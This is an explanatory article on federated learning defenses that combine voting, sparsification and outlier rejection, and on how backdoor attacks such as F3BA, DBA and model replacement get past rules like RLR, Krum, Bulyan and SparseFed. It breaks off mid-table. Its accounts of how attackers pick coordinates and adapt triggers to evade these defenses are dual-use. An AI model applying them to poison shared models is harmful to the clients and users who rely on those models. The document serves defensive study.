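# Federated learning defenses that combine voting and sparsification, and how well they resist backdoors

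## Federated learning, Byzantine clients and backdoors

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that many separate parties hold and do not share. These parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, called the client update. The server combines the client updates into one change to the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where photos and typed messages are too private or too bulky to collect in a data center.

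Because the server never sees the clients' data, it cannot check what a client trained on, or whether it trained at all. Researchers call a client Byzantine if it may send the server anything. The term comes from older work on computer systems in which some machines fail in arbitrary ways. Broken hardware or an attacker can make a client Byzantine.

In one family of defenses, the clients or the server set most of each update to zero, count votes on what remains, and drop contributions that conflict with the rest. This combination is a response to how ordinary federated learning works and to the shortcomings of earlier defenses.

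### One round of training

At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters w. Client k makes one or more passes over its nₖ examples, adjusting the parameters after each small batch, and arrives at its own version wₖ. Its update is the difference Δₖ = wₖ − w. The server then takes a weighted average, in which a client with more examples counts for more:

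w′ = w + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

Here n is the total number of examples that the round's clients hold, and w′ is the model that starts the next round. McMahan and colleagues called this rule federated averaging, or FedAvg. In their version the clients send whole models instead of differences, which gives the same result because the averaging weights add up to one.

FedAvg contains no defense. A client can manipulate its weight in the average by lying about the size of its dataset, as *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2023) points out, but an attacker hardly needs to. Suppose five clients have equal amounts of data, and four honest ones send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 for a single coordinate (one parameter's position in the update). Those values average 1.1. If the fifth client sends −14.4, the average of all five is −2.0, so the parameter moves backwards almost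 twice as far as the honest clients would have moved it forwards.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that when a server takes a weighted sum of updates, with any fixed non-zero weights, a single Byzantine client that knows the other updates can make the result equal any vector.

### Older rules that resist extreme updates

The obvious fix is to replace the average with a statistic that one extreme value cannot move far. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyzes two. The coordinate-wise median is the middle value in each coordinate, which is 1.0 in the example. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean removes the largest fraction β and the smallest fraction β of the values in each coordinate, then averages the rest. With β at one fifth, the server drops −14.4 and 1.5 and gets about 0.97.

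Yin and colleagues also worked out how much error remains when m machines hold n examples each and a share α of the machines is Byzantine. For strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum, the error of the trimmed mean is of the order α/√n + 1/√(nm), up to logarithmic factors, and they showed that no method can beat that order. The second term is the ordinary error of learning from finite data. The first is the error the attackers add. It shrinks as each machine holds more data but does not vanish, because Byzantine machines that send only moderate values are hard to detect and can still do noticeable harm.

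Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates instead of single coordinates. Let n now stand for the number of clients and f for the number of Byzantine clients to tolerate. For each update, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances. The server applies the update with the lowest total and discards the others. In the example, with f = 1, each update's score uses its two nearest neighbors. The value 1.0 scores 0.05 and wins, 1.1 scores 0.10, and −14.4 scores about 468. If the score counted distances to all the other updates, colluding clients could send remote updates to shift the center of the whole group, then win by placing another update there.

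The proof for Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, so tolerating one attacker takes at least five clients. It also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution, and that their random noise is small next to the true gradient (the direction in which the loss changes fastest). The noise condition gets harder to meet as the number of parameters grows. In practice, many people prefer MultiKrum, which averages several low-scoring updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof of MultiKrum's robustness.

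A second problem with distance is that, in large models, it can hide a large change to a single coordinate. Suppose two honest updates differ by about 0.01 in every coordinate. With a million coordinates, the distance between them is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. An update that matches an honest one except for a difference of 10 in one coordinate is just as close, even though that difference is a thousand times larger than usual between honest clients. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) made this argument and proposed a two-step rule called Bulyan. The server first runs Krum repeatedly, moving the selected update into a pool each time, until the pool holds n − 2f updates. Then, in each coordinate, it averages only the n − 4f values nearest to the pool's median. A large change in one coordinate can get through the first step, but the second removes it unless other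 clients moved that coordinate in a similar way, which makes the second step close to a vote on each coordinate. Bulyan needs more honest clients than Krum, since it requires n ≥ 4f + 3, or seven clients to tolerate one attacker.

All of these rules require the server to see individual updates. Some federated systems prevent this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, because a single update can leak information about a client's data. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) stressed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that this protection also hides malicious clients' updates.

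### Backdoors and untargeted attacks

The rules above were developed to keep training on course when an attacker tries to lower the model's overall accuracy or prevent training from converging. P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, call such attacks untargeted. A backdoor attacker instead wants a model that works well but gives one chosen answer whenever a particular trigger is present. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a street sign detector that reads signs correctly, except that it mistakes a stop sign with a certain sticker for a speed limit sign.

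A backdoor attacker's goal can be written as the sum of two losses, one on ordinary examples with their true labels and one on triggered examples with the attacker's label. Honest clients minimize the first loss too, which is the main reason a backdoored update can look honest. In the experiments of *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020), for example, the attacker trained on the original images and their backdoored versions at the same time. An attacker who knows how the server detects anomalies can also train the update to stay close to normal ones, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did.

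An aggregation rule can satisfy its mathematical guarantee and still admit a backdoor. Blanchard and colleagues required that the update chosen by the server should point, on average, roughly in the direction of the true gradient, and a backdoored update that also improves the main task may well do so. If Krum selects such an update, it becomes the entire change for that round because Krum doesn't average it with the others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported that Krum made their attack stronger.

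Three attacks recur in tests of defenses:

- BadNets uses a fixed trigger, a small pattern of altered pixels that is the same in every poisoned image.
- The distributed backdoor attack, or DBA, splits one trigger into pieces among several malicious clients, so that no single client trains on the full pattern that later sets off the backdoor.
- Update scaling, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues call model replacement, enlarges a malicious update so that averaging with honest ones does not wash it out.

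The large size of a scaled update can help a defense detect it. Opinions differ on how much scaling matters in practice. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes scaling as highly effective but less realistic, because it requires a stronger attacker who acts when the model is close to its final state. According to the paper, the more plausible threat is a group of malicious clients that send modest backdoored updates over many rounds.

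A backdoor's trigger can also be an ordinary feature of the scene, such as a car with a racing stripe, rather than a pixel pattern. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concentrated on these semantic backdoors, which don't require anyone to tamper with the image at test time.

### Two numbers for judging a defense

The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly.

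Neither clean accuracy nor ASR is enough to judge a defense on its own. Backdoors barely affect clean accuracy, which is why they are hard to identify, according to Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning*. A low ASR is easy to achieve if the model doesn't have to be useful. Yin and colleagues mention a server that outputs zero whatever the clients send. No attacker can influence this server, but it also learns nothing. A defense succeeds when ASR falls and clean accuracy stays near the level that the same system reaches without an attack.

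A reported ASR can be above zero even without a backdoor. A clean model sometimes gives the attacker's label by mistake, and if the test includes images that really belong to the attacker's class, correct answers count as successes. In a balanced test with ten classes, those images alone can add up to ten percentage points. The ASR may also have been high earlier in training even if it is low at the end. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for even a single round, since a vulnerability is dangerous before someone patches it.

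### What the attacker controls

An ASR also means little without a description of the attacker. The weakest attacker can alter only the data on compromised clients, for instance by adding triggers and changing labels, while the training software runs as intended. A stronger attacker controls the training itself. The attacker in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' work can choose the data, the learning rate and the number of passes, edit the trained parameters before sending them, and change all this from round to round, but cannot control the server's aggregation rule or the honest clients.

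What an attacker knows is separate from what it controls. In the proofs of Blanchard and colleagues, the Byzantine clients know the server's rule, see every other client's update before they send their own, and work together. Few real attackers would have all these advantages, but the assumption is sensible for a proof because a guarantee against the strongest opponent also covers weaker ones. An experiment with a weak attacker doesn't provide the same guarantee against stronger ones. A defense that stops an attacker who only edits data may fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defense and designs the update to get around it.

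Standard attack labels can mislead because papers define them differently. Nguyen and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker can manipulate the data and settings of local training, while P V and colleagues use the term for an attacker with complete knowledge. It is safer to check what the attacker in a given test could do than to rely on the label. The share of clients the attacker controls matters just as much, since every majority-based rule fails once the attackers are numerous enough.

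### When honest clients disagree

The proofs for the median, the trimmed mean and Krum assume that honest clients' data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Real clients' data seldom are, since one person may photograph dogs and another food. McMahan and colleagues included non-IID data in their definition of the federated learning problem, and allowed a client's local loss to be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the loss over all clients' data. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, distinguish differences in labels, features and quantity, and warn that these differences weaken robust aggregation and create more opportunities for poisoning attacks.

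In experiments, researchers usually create label differences artificially by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions. With ten classes and a parameter of 0.1, one or two classes make up most of a typical client's examples. With a parameter of 100, all the clients have similar mixes, so a test that uses only high values is easier for a defense to pass.

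In the earlier example with five clients and one coordinate, suppose all the clients are honest and the coordinate matters only for recognizing a rare bird that one of them has photographed. The updates are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. If the server takes the average, which is 1, the model learns something about the bird, but the median is 0, so it would learn nothing. From the updates alone, the server cannot tell this client from an attacker teaching the model a trigger that no one else has seen, because in both cases one client sends a large update to a coordinate the others leave unchanged. Strict outlier rejection therefore loses what clients with rare data know, while loosening it leaves room for backdoors. More clients do not solve the problem when each of them is unusual in its own way.

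### Sparsification, voting and outlier rejection

Sparsification means setting most coordinates to zero and keeping a chosen few, often using a mask, which is a list of zeros and ones that marks which to keep. It was first used to save bandwidth. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second or less, and one of their small digit-recognition networks had 1,663,370 parameters, about 6.7 MB at four bytes each. Keeping one coordinate in a hundred would leave fewer than 17,000 values to send, plus a record of their positions. A later argument for sparsification was security. If only a few coordinates may change, a malicious update has fewer places to store a backdoor, though how much that helps depends on who picks the coordinates.

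Voting limits each client's influence. In a sign vote, each client sends only whether each coordinate should rise or fall. In the first example, the result is four to one for a rise, and the −14.4 that distorted the average counts the same as −0.01 would. An attacker therefore gains no votes by scaling up an update, and its influence depends on how many clients it controls. Voting is most vulnerable when the count is close. If eight honest clients split four to four, two malicious ones decide the outcome.

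Outlier rejection means dropping or shrinking updates that differ too much from the others by some measure, such as their length, their direction, or how often their signs match the majority's. Krum is an early example. When combined with voting, outlier rejection can remove suspicious clients before the count, which leaves a colluding group with fewer votes to swing a coordinate where the result is close. It can also remove honest clients whose data is unusual, such as a bird photographer.

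## Robust Learning Rate and votes on update signs

A sign vote can save bandwidth as well as limit each client's influence. In *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018) had each machine send one bit per coordinate instead of the usual 32, to spend less time on communication when training large models across many machines. Robust Learning Rate (RLR), a backdoor defense from 2020, also counts signs, but the server uses the count to decide whether to apply or reverse the averaged update for each parameter.

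### One bit per coordinate

In signSGD with majority vote, every machine estimates the gradient from a small batch of its data and sends the server only the signs. The server adds up the signs in each coordinate and sends back the sign of the total. All the machines then change that parameter by the same small amount η:

x′ = x − η · sign(Σₘ sign(gₘ))

Here gₘ is the gradient estimate of machine m. The formula subtracts because a gradient points in the direction that increases the loss. As in any sign vote, scaling up a machine's gradient does not give it more influence.

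Bernstein and colleagues proved that training converges if fewer than half of the machines are adversarial. The guarantee weakens as the adversarial share α grows, because the noise term in their bound is proportional to 1/(1 − 2α). That factor is about 1.7 when one in five machines is adversarial and 7 when three in seven are.

The proof covers only adversaries that multiply each coordinate of their own gradient by a number chosen before they see the gradient. Such an adversary can invert or randomize its votes, but it can't guarantee a vote to increase a particular coordinate. A client planting a backdoor doesn't have this limit, because it trains on triggered examples and votes for the updates that fit them. The theorem also guarantees only that training approaches points where the gradient vanishes. Bernstein and colleagues state that they guarantee nothing about the quality of those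 points, so one of them could be a backdoored model.

In their experiments, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photo collection with seven machines. The network still learned when three machines inverted their votes, although the learning rate had to be lowered to keep training stable. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, they compared the majority vote with MultiKrum. With seven machines, MultiKrum can tolerate at most two adversaries. It failed badly when there were more, while the majority vote got worse gradually. The adversaries in these tests inverted or randomized their gradients, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors.

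Voting on signs also discards the size of each gradient. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a gradient that equals 50 one time in ten and −1 the rest of the time. Its average is 4.1, but nine votes in ten are negative, so the majority usually moves the parameter the wrong way. They exclude such cases by assuming that the noise has a single peak and is symmetric around the true gradient, which was approximately true in their measurements on CIFAR-10.

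That assumption is harder to defend in federated learning. The proof treats every honest machine as a noisy observer of the same gradient, but clients with non-IID data have different gradients. If one client in ten has a large gradient in some coordinate and the other nine have small gradients of the opposite sign, the nine outvote the one every time, just as in the counterexample.

### Reversing the step where clients disagree

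Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, kept the averaged update and used the vote to set its direction. For each coordinate k, the server adds up the signs of the client updates Δᵢ and takes the absolute value:

S[k] = | Σᵢ sgn(Δᵢ[k]) |

The server multiplies the averaged update at coordinate k by a learning rate, which gives the rule its name. The learning rate is the usual η if S[k] is at least a chosen threshold θ, and −η if S[k] is below θ, which reverses the update at that coordinate.

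RLR reverses the step on coordinates with low vote totals, rather than skipping it, to undo backdoors. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, explain that RLR assumes honest and malicious updates mostly point in different directions, so attackers change the distribution of signs. Coordinates where the attackers oppose the honest clients should then have low totals, and reversing the step there should move the model away from the backdoor.

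This works only if the threshold θ lies within a certain range. If the honest clients leave a coordinate alone and f attackers all push it the same way, S equals f, so θ must be greater than f. If all the honest clients agree and all the attackers oppose them, S equals n − 2f, where n is the total number of clients. θ must therefore be at most n − 2f, or the server would reverse an update that every honest client supports. With 20 clients and four attackers, θ should be between 5 and 12.

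In an example with a threshold of 8, 16 honest clients vote alongside four attackers who all want a parameter to rise. If the honest clients split 8 to 8, the vote is 12 to 8 for a rise. The sum of the signs is 4, which is below the threshold, so the server reverses the step. If two more honest clients happen to favour a rise, the vote is 14 to 6, the sum is 8, and the step stands, as the attackers wanted.

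RLR harms learning from rare data more than the median does. At the bird photographer's coordinate, where the average was 1 and the median 0, the sum of signs is only 1. With a threshold of 2 or more, RLR therefore moves the parameter by −1. This makes the model worse at recognizing the bird, in the same way that RLR is designed to weaken a backdoor.

A parameter can move against the majority vote even when the count is high, because the server counts the updates' signs but averages their values. Suppose the 16 honest clients each send −1 and the four attackers each send +10. The signs add up to −12, which passes a threshold of 8 in absolute value, but the average is (40 − 16)/20 = +1.2, so the parameter rises. RLR alone therefore lacks signSGD's protection against scaling. Fang and Chen point out that RLR changes only the learning rate and so works with any aggregation rule. The server could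 apply it to a majority vote instead of an average, or first clip the updates, which means shrinking any that exceed a maximum length. Clipping limits an update's total size, but an attacker can still concentrate that size in a few coordinates.

One practical advantage of RLR over Krum and Bulyan is that the server needs only the sum of the updates and the sum of their signs for each coordinate. In principle, it could get both through secure aggregation without seeing any individual update, provided something stops a client from reporting a vote of +50 instead of +1.

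### How many coordinates four attackers can win

The value of a sign vote depends on how much the honest clients agree. Consider a plain majority vote first, with the same 16 honest clients and four attackers. The attackers win a coordinate if at least seven honest clients happen to vote with them, since that makes the count 11 to 9. If each honest vote is an independent coin flip, this happens with probability

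P(at least 7 of 16) = 1 − 14,893/65,536 ≈ 0.77

Without the attackers, the 16 honest clients would have moved the parameter in that direction about 40% of the time, so four malicious votes out of 20 nearly double the rate.

If each honest client instead opposes the attackers with probability 0.8, the chance that seven or more of the 16 vote with the attackers drops to about 3%. A majority vote therefore protects coordinates on which honest clients broadly agree, but fails on most of the others. An attacker who can store a backdoor in the coordinates where honest clients disagree has little need to win the vote elsewhere.

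RLR changes both numbers. The table below gives the share of coordinates that move in the attackers' direction, assuming all updates are the same size, so the average always has the majority's sign.

| Rule | Honest votes are coin flips | Each honest client opposes the attackers with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 77% | 3% |
| RLR, threshold 6 | 50% | 32% |
| RLR, threshold 8 | 33% | 57% |

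In the first column, RLR works as intended. With a threshold of 8, the attackers need ten honest clients to vote with them instead of seven, and the server reverses many of the steps they would have won. In the second column, the rule helps the attackers. On average, about 13 clients vote against the attackers' sign and seven vote for it. The sum of about 6 reflects a clear majority but is below 8, so the server takes the step that the majority opposed. With 20 honest clients, the same 80% agreement and no attackers, the server would reverse only about 9% of such coordinates.

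Lowering the threshold to 6 reduces the problem but lets more of the attackers' changes through, so any choice of threshold is a compromise between the two columns. The exact percentages won't carry over to an actual network, where votes are not independent and updates differ in size. The conflict will remain, because a fixed threshold can't separate low counts caused by attackers from those caused by disagreement among honest clients.

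This suggests that attackers could get around the rule if they can predict which coordinates will fall short of the threshold. The server will reverse the updates at those coordinates, so attackers can adjust what they send accordingly.

### What the first tests and a later retest found

Ozdayi and colleagues tested RLR against backdoor attacks in several settings. They reported that it either eliminated the backdoor or greatly reduced its success, with minimal effect on model accuracy, and that it significantly outperformed some other recent defenses.

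*Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) tested these claims again. In each round, the server picked ten of 100 clients, one of them malicious. The threshold was 4, as in the original paper. The attacker used BadNets, and the clients' data were IID, which is the easier case for a defense. The table shows the average ASR and the clean accuracy.

| Network and dataset | ASR, FedAvg | ASR, RLR | Clean accuracy, FedAvg | Clean accuracy, RLR |
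|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | 99.97% | 5.38% | 89.05% | 86.86% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 70.20% | 66.32% | 80.38% | 77.57% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 73.13% | 77.46% | 83.86% | 80.70% |

On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of clothing, RLR practically eliminated the backdoor but lowered accuracy by about two points. On CIFAR-10, with much larger networks, it lowered accuracy by about three points and did almost nothing to stop the backdoor. The attack was BadNets, one of the simplest backdoor attacks, and the attacker did not try to evade the vote. Other defenses could stop this attack, since MultiKrum held it to an average ASR of about 3% on both CIFAR-10 networks.

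The rule failed on CIFAR-10 even though the attacker held only one vote in ten, and this may be partly because honest clients disagree with each other. The same study trained the small network on Fashion-MNIST with no malicious clients and found that RLR still reversed a significant share of the coordinates. With ten clients and a threshold of 4, a coordinate passes only if the split is at least 7 to 3. If each client's sign were a coin flip, the vote would fall short of that about 66% of the time. If honest clients don't tend to agree on the sign of most coordinates, which is plausible in a network with millions of them, the server reverses many steps in each round that have nothing to do with an attack.

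The study also tested an adaptive attack designed around these unnecessary reversals. The attack poisons the few layers that matter most to the backdoor, and one version also exploits the sign reversal directly. That version reached an average ASR of about 41% on Fashion-MNIST, where RLR had stopped BadNets. It stayed around 1% on the two CIFAR-10 networks, but another version, which poisons the critical layers without exploiting the reversal, averaged 72% on ResNet-18 and 89% on VGG19. RLR stopped one of the two versions in each case, so it offers little protection against an attacker who can choose the version that works on a given model.

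### F3BA and changes to parameters that few clients care about

Fang and Chen's Focused-Flip Federated Backdoor Attack (F3BA) gets around the vote in a different way. It assumes the attacker fully controls training on the malicious clients but has no influence on the server or the honest clients. The attack deliberately changes around 1% of the parameters, choosing those that matter least to the ordinary task. It also adapts the trigger to the model instead of using a fixed pattern. It doesn't enlarge the updates, so they stand out less.

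Fang and Chen tested it with 20 clients, four of them malicious, using a small network on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, which is harder and has many more classes. The clients' data were non-IID, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1.0. In some earlier tests, including those of the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), a fixed number of malicious clients took part in every round. Fang and Chen considered this unrealistic because a server doesn't know which clients are malicious, so they selected clients at random.

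Before attacking anything, they measured what each defense costs when all the clients are honest:

| Rule | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 71.70% | 37.80% |
| RLR | 65.57% | 33.15% |
| Bulyan | 61.01% | 28.90% |

RLR lowered accuracy by about six points on CIFAR-10 and almost five on Tiny-ImageNet, where five points is an eighth of the model's accuracy. These losses are larger than those in the retest with IID data, as expected if disagreement between honest clients causes most of the reversals. They are also hard to reconcile with the minimal influence on accuracy that Ozdayi and colleagues reported, although the networks and data were different.

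Fang and Chen found that F3BA, an attack that RLR's designers had not considered, easily broke through RLR on both datasets. DBA failed against RLR on Tiny-ImageNet in the same setup, as did Neurotoxin, an attack built to make backdoors last longer.

Their explanation is that F3BA hardly alters the vote. During training, they tracked the share of coordinates that RLR reversed. DBA raised this share well above its level under plain FedAvg, while F3BA left it almost unchanged. They attribute this to F3BA flipping only a few parameters that matter little to the main task. Honest votes on such parameters are also probably close to random, so four coordinated votes can have a large influence.

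The measurement supports only part of this explanation. If F3BA deliberately alters about 1% of coordinates, a server that reversed all of them would raise the overall share of reversed coordinates by at most one percentage point. A nearly flat curve therefore shows that the attack doesn't disturb the vote as a whole, but not that the altered coordinates escaped reversal.

The adapted trigger may also contribute more to F3BA's success than the flipped signs do. Fang and Chen measured what each part of F3BA added against CRFL, a defense that clips the model's parameters and adds random noise to them. After 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, ordinary backdoor training reached an ASR of 84.45%. Adding the sign flips raised it to 85.58%, and adapting the trigger as well raised it to 98.79%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the flips had a larger effect, raising the ASR from 50.81% to 71.41% after 50 rounds, but adapting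 the trigger again added more. Fang and Chen didn't report the same breakdown for RLR, so it is unclear how much each part contributed there.

The attack has two ways of choosing unimportant parameters, and their results against different defenses fit the arithmetic above. The default tends to pick parameters with large values or large recent changes. It worked faster against RLR because, according to Fang and Chen, RLR limits only the signs of updates and not the size of any single update. It failed against Bulyan, which removes values far from the median. To get past Bulyan, the attack had to use only small parameters with small changes, and it needed more rounds.

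Bulyan was the stronger defense overall. Fang and Chen configured it for up to four malicious clients, the most that its condition n ≥ 4f + 3 allows with 20 clients, and then varied the real number. These are the results after 100 rounds:

| Malicious clients among 20 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Tiny-ImageNet | ASR, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.30% | 10.36% | 26.31% | 9.98% |
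| 4 | 63.33% | 61.20% | 25.74% | 92.51% |
| 6 | 61.02% | 80.87% | 22.66% | 99.98% |
| 8 | 56.76% | 88.89% | 18.96% | 100% |

With two attackers, the ASR on CIFAR-10 is about what a clean model could produce in a ten-class test. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has many more classes, an ASR of 9.98% is less reassuring, especially since it had risen from 1.12% after 50 rounds. The backdoor may still have been growing when the test ended.

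The row with four attackers matters most because the backdoor succeeded even though 20 clients and four attackers satisfy Bulyan's condition. Like Krum's guarantee, Bulyan's doesn't rule out backdoors.

Bulyan's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher with two attackers (66.30%) than without any (61.01%). Attackers don't improve a model, so the runs probably differed in some other way, and differences of a few points between Fang and Chen's tables are weak evidence. The jumps in ASR are far too large for such differences between runs to explain.

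Adding more honest clients slowed F3BA but didn't stop it. With four malicious clients among 100 and 40 clients sampled per round, its ASR against undefended FedAvg on CIFAR-10 was 12% after 25 rounds and 75% after 100. DBA reached 24%. When Fang and Chen made the data more uneven across clients by lowering the Dirichlet parameter, ASR rose and clean accuracy fell. F3BA also succeeded against SparseFed, a defense that applies only the largest changes to the model.

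Fang and Chen recommended Bulyan or CRFL to practitioners when clean accuracy is already satisfactory or less important. Their recommendation did not include RLR.

### Newer attacks that adapt their triggers

Researchers still use RLR as a baseline for new defenses, including Lockdown, in which clients vote on which parameters to keep. Results from 2025 conflict on how well RLR resists attacks that optimize the trigger during training, such as F3BA. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defenses, found that no robust aggregation rule reliably stopped trigger-optimizing attacks. RLR was the only partial exception. It weakened the A3FL attack on CIFAR-10 and stopped it completely on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. *BackFed* suggests that reversing the malicious updates may break the link between the optimized trigger and the attacker's label.

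*FedBAP* (2025) reports almost the opposite for the same attack. Under RLR, A3FL reached a peak ASR of 99.99% and an average of 86.66%, compared with an average of 99.97% under FedAvg. BadNets peaked at 100% and had the same average under RLR as A3FL. Clean accuracy was about 91%, one to two points below FedAvg.

The two studies may have tested slightly different versions of the rule. *FedBAP* describes RLR as shrinking the learning rate in contested coordinates, whereas the original rule reverses its sign. If *FedBAP*'s experiments followed that description, they left out the reversal that *BackFed* credits with stopping A3FL. Differences in the threshold, the number of attackers or the mix of data could also explain the gap, since the vote is sensitive to all three.

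## SparseFed and keeping only the largest changes

Robust Learning Rate moves every parameter in every round, either forwards or backwards. In *SparseFed*, Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) proposed a server that combines the client updates, changes only the k coordinates where the total is largest, and holds back the rest. They reasoned that attackers push the model in a different direction from most honest clients, so the coordinates an attack needs will usually miss the top k. SparseFed has no formal vote, but a coordinate usually needs a push from many clients to reach the top k.

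### Clip, average, select, carry over

SparseFed first clips each update to a maximum length L, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The server then averages the clipped updates into u and adds the result to a memory vector W, which holds whatever earlier rounds left over. It picks the k coordinates of that sum with the largest absolute values, applies them to the model x at learning rate λ, and keeps the remainder:

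Δ = topₖ(W + u)

x′ = x + λΔ

W′ = W + u − Δ

In an example with six coordinates, let L = 5 and k = 2. Three honest clients send updates of length 5. An attacker wants to raise coordinate 6, which the honest clients leave alone, and sends an update of 50 there. Clipping cuts this to 5. In the second round, each of the four clients repeats its update.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
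| Honest client A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest client B | 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Honest client C | 4 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker, clipped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 2.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Applied in round 1 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carried over | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Total in round 2 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Applied in round 2 | 2.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

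The attacker's 1.25 is just below the cutoff in round 1. Without clipping, it would have been 12.5, the largest value. In an experiment by Panda and colleagues on CIFAR-10, top-k selection without clipping likewise did nothing to stop an attack.

In round 2, the attacker's change has built up to 2.5 in memory, and the server applies all of it. Without the memory, training would lose every small change that honest clients make. Panda and colleagues proved that, with the memory, training without attackers converges at the same asymptotic rate as ordinary gradient descent. But the memory also means that top-k selection only postpones changes. Apart from momentum, which the experiments also used, everything the clients send either reaches the model eventually or remains in W. The delay helps if honest clients push the other way in the meantime and cancel the attacker's change, but none do at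 coordinate 6.

Like RLR, SparseFed could work with secure aggregation if the server has some assurance that each client clipped its own update. Panda and colleagues sketched a cryptographic proof of an update's length for this purpose but did not build it. The basic version saves no upload bandwidth because clients send full updates and the server selects the largest changes.

### A bound on how far attackers can move the model

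Panda and colleagues measured robustness by a certified radius, an upper limit on the distance between the final model trained under attack and the model the same training would have produced without the attack. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all coordinates. Attackers contribute to it directly, through the updates they send, and indirectly, because honest clients that start from a slightly altered model compute different updates. The indirect effect can compound from round to round, but earlier proofs for rules such as Krum cover only a single round.

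With sparsification, and with 2k smaller than the number of parameters d, their bound is

R = Λ · (1 + 2kc)^Λ · (ρ + 2γ)

Without sparsification, it is Λ · (1 + dc)^Λ · ρ. Λ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds. The other symbols stand for the conditions that the bound needs:

- Attackers can change the combined update by at most ρ in any round. Clipping ensures this, and ρ grows with L and with the share of malicious clients.
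- If two models are a distance D apart, their updates on the same data differ by at most c · D in every coordinate. For a network with a single layer, Panda and colleagues calculated c = 1/4.
- The change that the server applies differs from the combined update by at most γ. This stays small only if the top k coordinates hold most of the total.

The bound does not require IID data. Sparsification replaces d with 2k, which slows the compounding, but adds 2γ to the error in each round. Panda and colleagues acknowledge this added error but argue that the slower compounding outweighs it.

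The published proof has a gap. One step uses (1 + 2kc)^λ as an upper bound on 1 + 2kcλ, where λ is the learning rate in one round. This bound holds only when λ is at least 1, but the CIFAR experiments used rates of at most 0.2. With 2kc = 10 and λ = 0.1, for example, the supposed bound is about 1.27, while 1 + 2kcλ is 2. The proof is sound up to that step and shows that the distance grows by a factor of at most 1 + 2kcλ per round, plus the newly added error, so a smaller k still gives slower growth.

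Even the corrected version guarantees little for a real network. The network in the CIFAR experiments had 6,568,640 parameters. With k = 1,000, c = 1/4 and a learning rate of 0.1, the factor is 51 per round, compared with about 164,000 without sparsification. Over the 2,400 rounds of training, both factors produce bounds too large to be useful. The measured distances on CIFAR-10 were about 31,000 with SparseFed and 73,000 with clipping alone, which is consistent with the theory's ranking of the two defenses. However, a short distance doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a backdoor may need only small changes.

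### Results on relabelled images

For CIFAR-10, Panda and colleagues split the training images among 10,000 simulated devices, giving each five images from a single class, an extreme form of non-IID data. The server picked 100 devices per round. On average, two of these were malicious, and the malicious devices sent identical updates. The attackers wanted the model to mislabel 500 particular test images. The experiments on CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST had the same share of attackers.

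The results give the share of chosen images to which the model assigned the attacker's label. They are not ASRs in the usual sense because these attacks had no trigger. The FEMNIST test was closer to a backdoor, with 1,000 of 35,000 devices trying to make the model classify every handwritten 7 as a 1. All four defenses in the table include clipping.

| Defense | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST |
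|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
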